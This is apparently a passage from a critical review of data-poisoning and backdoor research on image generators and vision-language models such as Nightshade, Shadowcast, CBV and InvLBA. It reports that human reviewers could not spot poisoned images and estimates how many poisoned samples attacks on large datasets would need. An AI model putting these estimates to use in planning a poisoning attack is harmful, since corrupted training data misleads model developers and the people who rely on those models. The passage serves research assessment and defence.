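Their theoretical explanation is also doubtful. They argue that a trigger works better if it makes the target class harder for a clean network to recognise, as Turner and colleagues found. But the optimisation rewards the surrogate for recognising that class. On the ten ImageNet classes, older triggers on real photographs lowered a clean network's confidence to 0.33, compared with 0.38 for InvLBA. Yet none of those older triggers succeeded more than 41% of the time.

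The evidence that the poisoned images are hard to spot is much stronger. Twenty people who had learned what triggers typically look like tried to pick the poisoned image out of groups of five. They were wrong 80.22% of the time, almost exactly the 80% expected from guessing.

### How the results apply to commercial models

None of these papers trains a model at the scale of current commercial ones. *Nightshade* comes closest, since it poisons SDXL, a leading public generator in 2023 that was trained on more than 600 million images. But it adds the poison only in a later update on 100,000 new images. If "dog" is as common in those images as in LAION-Aesthetic, about 100 clean captions contained the word, and the 200 poisoned ones outnumbered them two to one. This is realistic for a small company that updates a public model with its own collection, but not for one that trains on billions of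 images.

For the generator trained from scratch, the number of poisoned images needed grew in proportion to the number of clean images related to the concept, and averaged 2% of it. If that proportion held for the 600 million images of LAION-Aesthetic, an attacker would need about 1,400 poisoned images for "alien", 12,500 for "dragon" and 394,000 for "portrait". A tool with so many users seems able to supply the first two amounts, provided that the users all steer the concept towards the same substitute and nobody cleans the images first. However, the proportion was measured on a training set 600 times smaller, and may not hold for one as large as LAION-Aesthetic.

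The vision-language results are even harder to scale up. Shadowcast succeeded with 50 poisoned pairs and 3,500 clean ones, but the experiments don't show whether the number of poisoned pairs or their share of the dataset matters. If the share matters, a set of a million pairs would need about 14,000 poisoned ones. CBV poisons 5% of the images, which would be 30 million in a dataset the size of LAION-Aesthetic, so it plausibly threatens only someone who fine-tunes on a downloaded dataset, the case Guo and colleagues describe. InvLBA concerns datasets with at most a few thousand real images, and its attacker must also control the software that generates the other images.
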